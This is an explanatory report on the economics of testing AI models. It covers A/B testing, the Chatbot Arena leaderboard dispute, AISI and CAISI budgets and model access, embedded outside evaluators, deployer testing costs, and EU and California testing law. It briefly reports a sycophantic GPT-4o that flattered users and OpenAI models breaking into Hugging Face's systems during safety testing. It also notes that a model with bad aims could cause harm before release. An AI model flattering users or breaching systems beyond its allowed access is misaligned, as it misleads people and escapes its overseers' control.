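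The results from Bing carry over less well to A/B tests of the model itself. Bing is a mature product, and its engineers have already made most of the obvious improvements. Azevedo and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence from Microsoft that tests more often show clear effects in products with a shorter history of testing. If chatbots are like those products, their developers can find many improvements with fewer users than Bing needs. A start-up that can show each version to 500,000 people could detect a 0.6% relative change in an outcome that half of its users produce, such as returning within a week. For an outcome that only 1% of users produce, such as reporting a bad answer, the smallest relative change it could detect is about 5.6%.

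A developer can also show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. If the new model is no better, it should win about half the time. Detecting a true win rate of 51% takes about 19,600 independent comparisons:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 19,600

Many start-ups could collect that many from their own users or from paid raters. Here the large developer's main advantages are that it can try more versions, as in the Bing model, and that it can find rare problems that only show up across millions of conversations.

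A company with more users can measure their preferences more precisely, but this doesn't help if they prefer worse responses, as they seemed to with the sycophantic GPT-4o. A quick return to the results page is a fairly good sign that a search result was useless, but a chatbot's users may not find out for weeks that its advice was bad.

Developers with few users can also learn from public chatbot leaderboards, where people vote on pairs of answers. The votes give a small company comparisons it couldn't gather alone, but a developer that enters many versions of a model can gain more from them than one that enters a single version.

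## What happened when developers had unequal access to a public leaderboard?

The best-known public leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at UC Berkeley opened in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. How much the votes help small developers depends on the site's rules, which were publicly disputed in 2025.

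### How votes become ratings

A plain win rate would reward models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It assigns each model i a strength βᵢ, and the chance that a visitor prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them into scores:

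score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, we can infer that A is stronger than C, as long as the three faced similar questions.

Each score also contains random error. For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

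### Who got the tests and the data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million comparisons and examined 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's published data left out unreleased models, so to find them the team collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, asked the anonymous models who had trained them, and assigned each model to a company by its answer.

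The Leaderboard Illusion found 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard shortly before Meta launched Llama 4, and 43 when it included the leaderboard for images. On the main leaderboard, it found ten from Google, seven from Amazon, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Developers could see how their unreleased models scored and withdraw any whose scores they didn't want to publish. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Meta's count would probably have been lower in a quarter without a launch.

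Based on how often each developer's models appeared, the team also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question visitors ask it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to request the data and can get only 20% of it.

Private variants and Arena's choice of which models to show both increased a developer's share. GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 comparisons that the team collected on one day in February 2025. A model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI appeared in five of 151 on a day in March. These samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance alone.

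LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these findings. It puts the share of open models at 40.9% and objects to a figure of 8.8%. Much of that disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for models with fully open-source licences and counted open-weight models such as Llama separately. The two groups together make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also explained that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the biggest companies often had several of them. That justifies part of the gap, but those companies still received more data to help them stay ahead.

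Arena also retired models unevenly. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, although Arena's official list named only 47 as retired. Retirement can distort scores because visitors' questions change over time. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model that was good at Russian would have gained nothing from the increase. When Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four models, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

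### Training on Arena's questions

To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained a small model from the AI company Cohere three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena's share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
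|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. One likely reason is that visitors repeat questions. Of the questions sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and uses a model as its judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation measured across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations. The experiment shows that training on this data helps a model answer the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

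It is also unclear whether the trained model was a better product. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, did not improve, and Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain was narrow. However, MMLU mostly tests knowledge and wouldn't show whether answers had become clearer or more helpful. Someone who uses a chatbot as Arena's visitors do might well prefer the new version. A law firm that needs to analyse long contracts would learn little from the model's Arena score, because Arena limited questions to 12,000 characters.

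### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose that a developer enters N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true one plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the highest tends to be the one with the luckiest error. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far the highest of N such scores lies above the mean on average, in standard deviations:

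m(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

Multiplying m(N) by the standard error gives the expected gain in points.

| Equal variants | Standard deviations above the mean | Gain after 3,000 votes each | Gain after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

A developer that tested 27 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes each, would therefore gain about 13 points from luck alone. A 13-point lead means winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

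The two sides roughly agree about variants of equal quality. For 50 such variants and 3,000 votes, Singh and colleagues calculated a gain of 17.7 points using a cruder formula that overestimates the gain, and LMArena's simulation gave about 11. They disagree mainly about variants that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while their fuller description gives about 50 points from 20. The organisers object in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. This criticism is fair, because by the formula above the first figure requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, and the simulation can't show which is realistic.

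The organisers also object that the simulation combines luck with the choice of a better model, and helping developers choose is part of a benchmark's job. The two can be separated. Suppose that the true quality of 27 variants has a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value that Singh and colleagues use, and that each variant gets 3,000 votes. The standard deviation of the observed scores is then

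√(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21 points

and the highest score is on average 42 points above the mean. Luck's share of that gain equals its share of the variance, 6.3²/21², or about 9%. So about 4 of the 42 points are luck, and the other 38 come from finding a model that Arena's visitors really do prefer.

On these assumptions the published score is nearly right, but the leaderboard is still unfair to developers that can enter only one variant. They have to guess which of their candidates visitors will like, and on average they miss out on those 38 points.

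Visitors' preferences can also lead a developer away from a better product, as they seem to have done with the sycophantic GPT-4o. For Llama 4, Meta entered an experimental version customised to please human voters, so people could not get the model that had earned the score. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said it would add the publicly available version to the leaderboard and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

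### The researchers' own entries

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they entered their own models in March 2025. Two were copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, and the team didn't tell Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The team also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

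LMArena correctly pointed out that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But a developer that publishes only its better score still benefits from that noise. One pair of copies is too few to measure the average benefit, because the two scores could have landed 2 points apart or 30. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about twice what noise would typically produce, so it probably reflects a real difference in what visitors liked.

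Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and their co-authors came from universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The Cohere researchers disclose their affiliation and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's open-weight models less often than proprietary ones. According to LMArena, Cohere had nine pre-release tests in early 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count six private variants from Cohere, including those for the experiment, and say that Cohere had never used private testing before.

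The organisers also have a financial stake, which has grown since the dispute. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

### What Arena changed

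Under a policy that LMArena (2025) published in May, a score was "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label stayed until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena replaced this approach with a "preliminary" label for any model that had first been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

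Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck because they were not used in the selection. If the earlier votes still count, a 13-point gain based on 3,000 votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 3 points after 10,000. In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, which brings in votes faster.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the models differ. At least 20% of comparisons must be between publicly available models, and each of the rest must include one. Unreleased models can therefore supply at most 40% of the answers visitors see.

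Singh and colleagues recommended five changes. Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopts one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score | Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap; Arena's capacity is the limit |
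| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota |
| Show the pairs whose ratings are most uncertain | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

A developer can still test 27 variants and publish one score. The rules now make that score more accurate by showing readers when it is preliminary and letting later votes correct it, but they do much less to address unequal access to the test.

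### Rules or economies of scale

Most of the advantage came from Arena's rules and the developers' wealth. Visitors vote for free, and testing a 27th variant probably costs a developer about as much as testing the first. Each extra variant also adds less benefit than the one before. By the formula for the highest score, testing three variants brings 43% of the gain from testing 27. A small developer could therefore get much of the benefit if it knows private testing is available. Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers knew. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for.

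LMArena says the large companies have many entries because they develop more models. If so, their advantage begins with their research budgets, and a cap on entries would only partly remove it. Entering three variants instead of 27 would reduce the gain from luck from 13 points to 5, but a rich company could still test all 27 on its own users or on paid raters and enter the best three.

The conversation data is closer to an economy of scope, because a developer that tests one model on Arena also receives data for training the next. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena still gives developers conversation data from tests of unreleased models, so developers that enter more variants collect more of it.

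## Can governments, independent evaluators and other firms match the developers?

Anyone can vote on Arena, but a government can't learn from those votes whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Testers need expert questions and early access to find that out before the model's release. Government bodies and independent evaluators do this work with much less money than the developers have. Bigger budgets would only partly help, because the developers usually decide when outsiders see a model, how heavily they can use it and what they may publish about it.

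### Budgets and computing power

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The funding ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes a $10 million government loan that CAISI is spending over two years, which brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million.

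Congress has considered giving CAISSI more money. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was not enough and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. A procedural rule also prevented the committee from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. In November CAISSI's allocation was still $10 million.

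AISI's funding is larger and more settled. DSIT (2025), the UK science department that houses AISI, planned £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four. In October 2026 the government added £120 million but did not state over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The table uses the exchange rate from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts the £120 million to $161 million.

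| Body | Funding | In dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, current | $10 million a year, plus the loan | $15 million | 2026 |
| CAISSI, under the House bill | $20 million a year | $20 million | 2027–2032 |
| CAISSI, under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year | $100 million | 2027–2032 |
| AISI, first year of the plan | £66 million | $89 million | 2025/26 |
| AISI, rest of the plan | £60 million a year | $81 million | 2026/27–2029/30 |
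| AISI, new money | £120 million in total | $161 million | Not stated |

DSIT meant the £60 million a year to keep AISI's existing work going. That will be difficult if the cost of running the best available model keeps rising at least threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found it had. At a threefold annual rise, a test programme that cost £1 million to run in 2026/27 would cost £27 million in 2029/30, almost half the planned budget. The new money would help considerably, raising AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year for the three financial years from April 2027.

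The leading developers operate on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of them were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
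| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

CAISI's entire $10 million could rent about 570 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour. AISI says it has priority access to public research computers worth more than £1.5 billion (about $2 billion), which other researchers also use. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

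These totals cover research, training and answering customers' questions as well as testing. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, roughly half of it on research and training. If testing took 1% of that half, it would cost about $80 million, which is AISI's whole annual budget. The true share could be well above or below 1%, so we can conclude only that OpenAI could outspend AISI on testing with a small fraction of its computing budget.

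Outsiders also need much less computing power than developers do. They can test a finished model through its developer's interface without owning any chips, paying only for the tokens. The most expensive security evaluation considered so far, with 355 attempts of a billion tokens each, would cost $426,000 per model. Testing ten models a year would cost $4.3 million, or about 5% of AISI's budget and 43% of CAISSI's usual allocation. AISI can afford this, but CAISSI would struggle because it also has to pay its staff.

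Staff may be the tighter limit for both. AISI has more than 100 technical employees, although it pays less than private companies. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts CAISSI could hire, but withdrew it as well. CAISSI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The administration removed a new director in April after four days, his replacement resigned within months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now acting director.

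### Days instead of weeks

The testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 described obstacles that money alone would not remove. Some said they were getting much less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks. Several testers often have to share one connection to a model, and they reach its usage limit too soon to finish a large evaluation before the model comes out.

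Suppose four testers share a connection that allows 2 million tokens a minute. Each gets 500,000 a minute, or 720 million a day. A test of 500 attempts that uses 25 billion tokens would take each tester 35 days. A tester with five days could use only 3.6 billion, or about 7 million per attempt instead of 50 million. The score may then be only a lower bound on the model's capability. A richer tester on the same connection would face the same problem.

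The cost of writing tests is rising too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal said, the company would have to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test based on 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and it would become outdated as software makers found and fixed them.

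Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to the fact that companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". This could discourage an evaluator from publishing an embarrassing result. A larger grant wouldn't change that, though it could make the evaluator less dependent on the company for free computing.

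Testing just before release may also be too late. A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, long before customers get it. To catch this, outside testers need access to unfinished models, which requires far more cooperation from the developer than an early look at a finished model.

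### Access that others can withdraw

Government testers also depend on developers' goodwill. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to ensure the systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

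The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. AISI had lost access for 17 days, despite its budget and its good relations with the companies. Some testers now get only a few days with a model, so AISI could have missed the entire testing window for a model that came out in that period.

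CAISSI is closer to the developers but has trouble getting its findings heard. Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June, and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to act on its advice. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November White House officials had asked its staff to report to them informally. Some critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. While its reports stay private, its testing may inform the government but doesn't help customers, researchers or smaller developers.

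### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026 two developers began giving outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

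Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some might help criminals and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. This addresses several of the complaints from July. An evaluator with an employee's access can see how the company reached its conclusions, while one with a few days on a shared connection sees only what the model does. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

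Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

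METR could at least tell readers that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the omissions undisclosed, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what to make of it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

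OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

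These arrangements reduce the control gap that Adan and colleagues describe by giving evaluators more authority over their work, but the developer still chooses whom to admit and can decline to renew. They may also leave other evaluators further behind. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, while a university group still has the public interface and a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. The removals protect the developer's lead. If the missing evidence would have helped rivals catch up, embedding evaluators spreads knowledge about safety but not much about how to build better models.

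### What outsiders can do better

Developers know their own models best, but they often rely on published scores for rivals' models. An outsider can run the same test on everyone's models. The AI Security Institute did this with security tasks and found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model with a given capability. A developer might publish a similar comparison, but readers would wonder whether it had favoured its own models.

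Outsiders can also achieve economies of scale by using one test on many developers' models. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts wrote the questions, other specialists reviewed them, and Scale tested about 30 models. If each question took three hours of expert time at $100 an hour, the set cost $180,000, or about $6,000 per model. A developer that wrote the same kind of set itself and used it on four models would pay $45,000 per model.

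A developer could lower its average cost by testing every checkpoint, but it would still learn only about its own models. The DualChem results show a pattern across the industry. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, and their willingness to answer didn't depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. An outsider can promise this more convincingly than a company that trains models.

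Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, spreads another fixed cost across many organisations. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and each would otherwise have built or bought its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the standard tool for public bodies, nonprofits and companies, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm. They add that this would require sustained government support.

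Governments also have knowledge that private testers lack. A company that wants to know whether its model could help design a nuclear weapon has few employees who know how to design one, and can't lawfully look up the classified parts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce on national security testing, which CAISI leads. Its first members were the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend CAISI experts and technical facilities that would cost far more than $10 million a year to reproduce, so CAISI has more resources than its budget suggests.

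A government can also change the law so that its testers can demand access to models. Neither the UK nor the US has given its testing body a right to demand unreleased models, although the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself. But a government with legal power over a model may still not listen to its testers. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer found that its results had little influence on the decision.

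The best evidence that outside testing adds to the developers' own is that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Two of the richest developers had not dealt with these vulnerabilities, and AISI found them on a budget of roughly 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2025. Neither document lists any vulnerability found by CAISSI. AISI's larger budget and staff may explain the difference, but so may the US government's handling of CAISSI, and two organisations are too few to separate the explanations.

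### Do developers use the capacity they have?

An organisation that can afford a test may still choose not to run it or not to publish the result. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, checked how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of the people who label data. They examined 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. Each report received a score on every topic:

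- 0 if it contained no evaluation
- 1 if it mentioned the topic vaguely
- 2 if it gave concrete results but little about the method
- 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the results in context

The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party evaluations 2.64, on scores that measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found third-party studies by searching for each topic. Nearly every study they found therefore had something to report on that topic, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. A fairer reading is that developers often publish nothing on these subjects, and outsiders who study them usually explain their work well.

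Wealthier developers did not consistently disclose more. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, but OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. BigScience, a volunteer research project, averaged 0.86. Academic developers averaged 0.77 and companies 0.56. If lack of money were the main obstacle to disclosure, one would expect companies to score higher than academic developers.

Environmental reporting gives stronger evidence because it declined as developers grew richer. Its average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Meta used to report its models' energy use in detail, so large companies evidently can do it. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, one person from a for-profit developer said companies left the subject out to avoid looking bad. Another said evaluations often went ahead only if they helped sell the product, affected business results or were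 legally required.

Developers may also run tests without publishing the results. The study can't detect this, but for outsiders the effect is much the same as if the tests had not been run. Third parties can fill some of the gaps, particularly on bias and offensive content, which they can measure by using the model. They can't work out how much electricity training used, or how much the developer paid the people who labelled its data, unless the developer tells them. Only 8% of the developers' reports said anything about those workers.

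Outsiders also spread their attention unevenly. They mostly study popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, and models for smaller markets get little scrutiny from anyone. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. Developers have more commercial and political reason to test for such dangers, so the scores shouldn't be used to judge their testing in general.

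### Companies that use AI in their own products

Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms, news organisations and other companies that deploy models without building them, as Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios. These companies have much less to test than AISI or OpenAI. An insurer that uses a chatbot to answer questions about travel policies needs to know whether the answers are right, but not whether the model can prove theorems or break into a computer network.

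The insurer can work out how many test questions it needs with the same formulas as a larger test. To measure an error rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, it needs about 460 questions. To be 95% confident that a serious mistake happens less than once in 1,000 answers, it needs about 3,000 questions answered without one. To detect a difference between a 7% error rate for customers who write in Polish and a 5% rate for those who write in English, it needs about 2,250 questions from each group.

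Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about three cents a task to run on *CRM-Agent-Bench*, the test based on sales software, and Claude Opus 5 cost about 34 cents. The table applies those prices to the insurer and assumes that an employee earning $40 an hour spends five minutes checking each answer.

| What the insurer wants to know | Questions | Cost of running the cheaper model | Cost of running the dearer model | Cost of checking |
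|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 460 | $14 | $156 | $1,530 |
| Whether serious errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $90 | $1,020 | $10,000 |
| Whether two language groups get equally good answers | 4,500 | $135 | $1,530 | $15,000 |

Computing is a small part of the cost, even with the more expensive model. A large insurer could easily afford to run all of these tests and repeat them whenever the supplier changed the model. It also has an advantage over the developer, because it has records of what its customers ask and employees who know the right answers. Reuel and colleagues similarly argue that testing a deployed system takes knowledge of how people will use it, which the developer of the underlying model often lacks.

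Many deploying companies probably do less than this. Reuel and colleagues describe choosing a model by its published results as common practice, partly because it requires no computation. But those results may not cover what the insurer needs to know. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark is a poor guide to how it handles travel policies, and developers report little about whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. OpenAI's reporting on that topic averaged 1.18 out of 3, and Anthropic's averaged 0.67. An insurer that relied on those reports could easily miss a problem that affected only its Polish-speaking customers.

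Even technically skilled companies may get little help from public benchmarks. Cisco, which makes networking and security equipment, built a private benchmark for its new security models in July 2026 because it had no better way to measure them. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a public test, the developers may have trained on it. A private test avoids this problem. Cisco trains its own models, though, so it has more expertise than most companies that deploy AI.

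There is little public information on what deploying companies spend on testing. The closest figure for the UK is the size of the AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems and helps organisations show that their systems are trustworthy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it provides 12,500 jobs and contributes more than £1 billion a year to the economy, over 16 times AISI's planned annual budget. That total is only a loose guide because it includes work for governments and developers and leaves out companies that test their own systems. But it suggests that much of the testing and checking of AI takes place outside the leading developers and AISI.

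Small companies are in a weaker position than the insurer. A travel agency with five employees would need the same 3,000 questions to rule out the same rate of serious errors, and the $10,000 test could cost more than the chatbot saves it in a year. If the agency buys the chatbot from a software supplier with 100 similar customers, the supplier can run the test once for $100 per customer. The agency would then only have to check the questions specific to its business, such as those about its refund policy.

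## Do legal testing requirements favour large developers?

When the law requires a test, a developer has to run it even if it doesn't seem worth the money. Critics argue that these laws hurt small developers most, because compliance costs roughly the same whatever a firm's size and so takes a bigger share of a small firm's income.

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $2 million testing each model before release. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $20 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. If the larger firm releases ten models a year and the smaller firm one, the larger firm still spends only 0.1% of its revenue.

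The real gap could be wider, because a large firm may already run the tests. When California's legislature passed its AI safety law in 2025, it noted that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. Such a firm might pay for little more than extra paperwork, while the small firm has to pay the full $2 million, enough to employ ten engineers at $200,000 each.

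The example applies in practice, though, only if the law covers the small firm and the cost is about the same for both firms.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models.

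Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including red teaming, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. Neither article exempts small companies.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on testing, which names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers should get enough computing budget and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. They must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too.

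Small and medium-sized firms can put less detail in their reports and ask the EU's AI Office for help, but they still have to test their models. A firm that can't find a qualified outside evaluator can go ahead without one, provided it allows for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This helps a start-up whose model METR is too busy to evaluate, though the start-up's report may then convince fewer people.

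Most small AI companies never face these duties because they build on other developers' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies or fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

### What California and New York require

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California law, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

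The law doesn't prescribe any particular test. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have required outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped this requirement before passing the law.

A developer above 10²⁶ operations but below $500 million need only publish basic facts about each model, such as its languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

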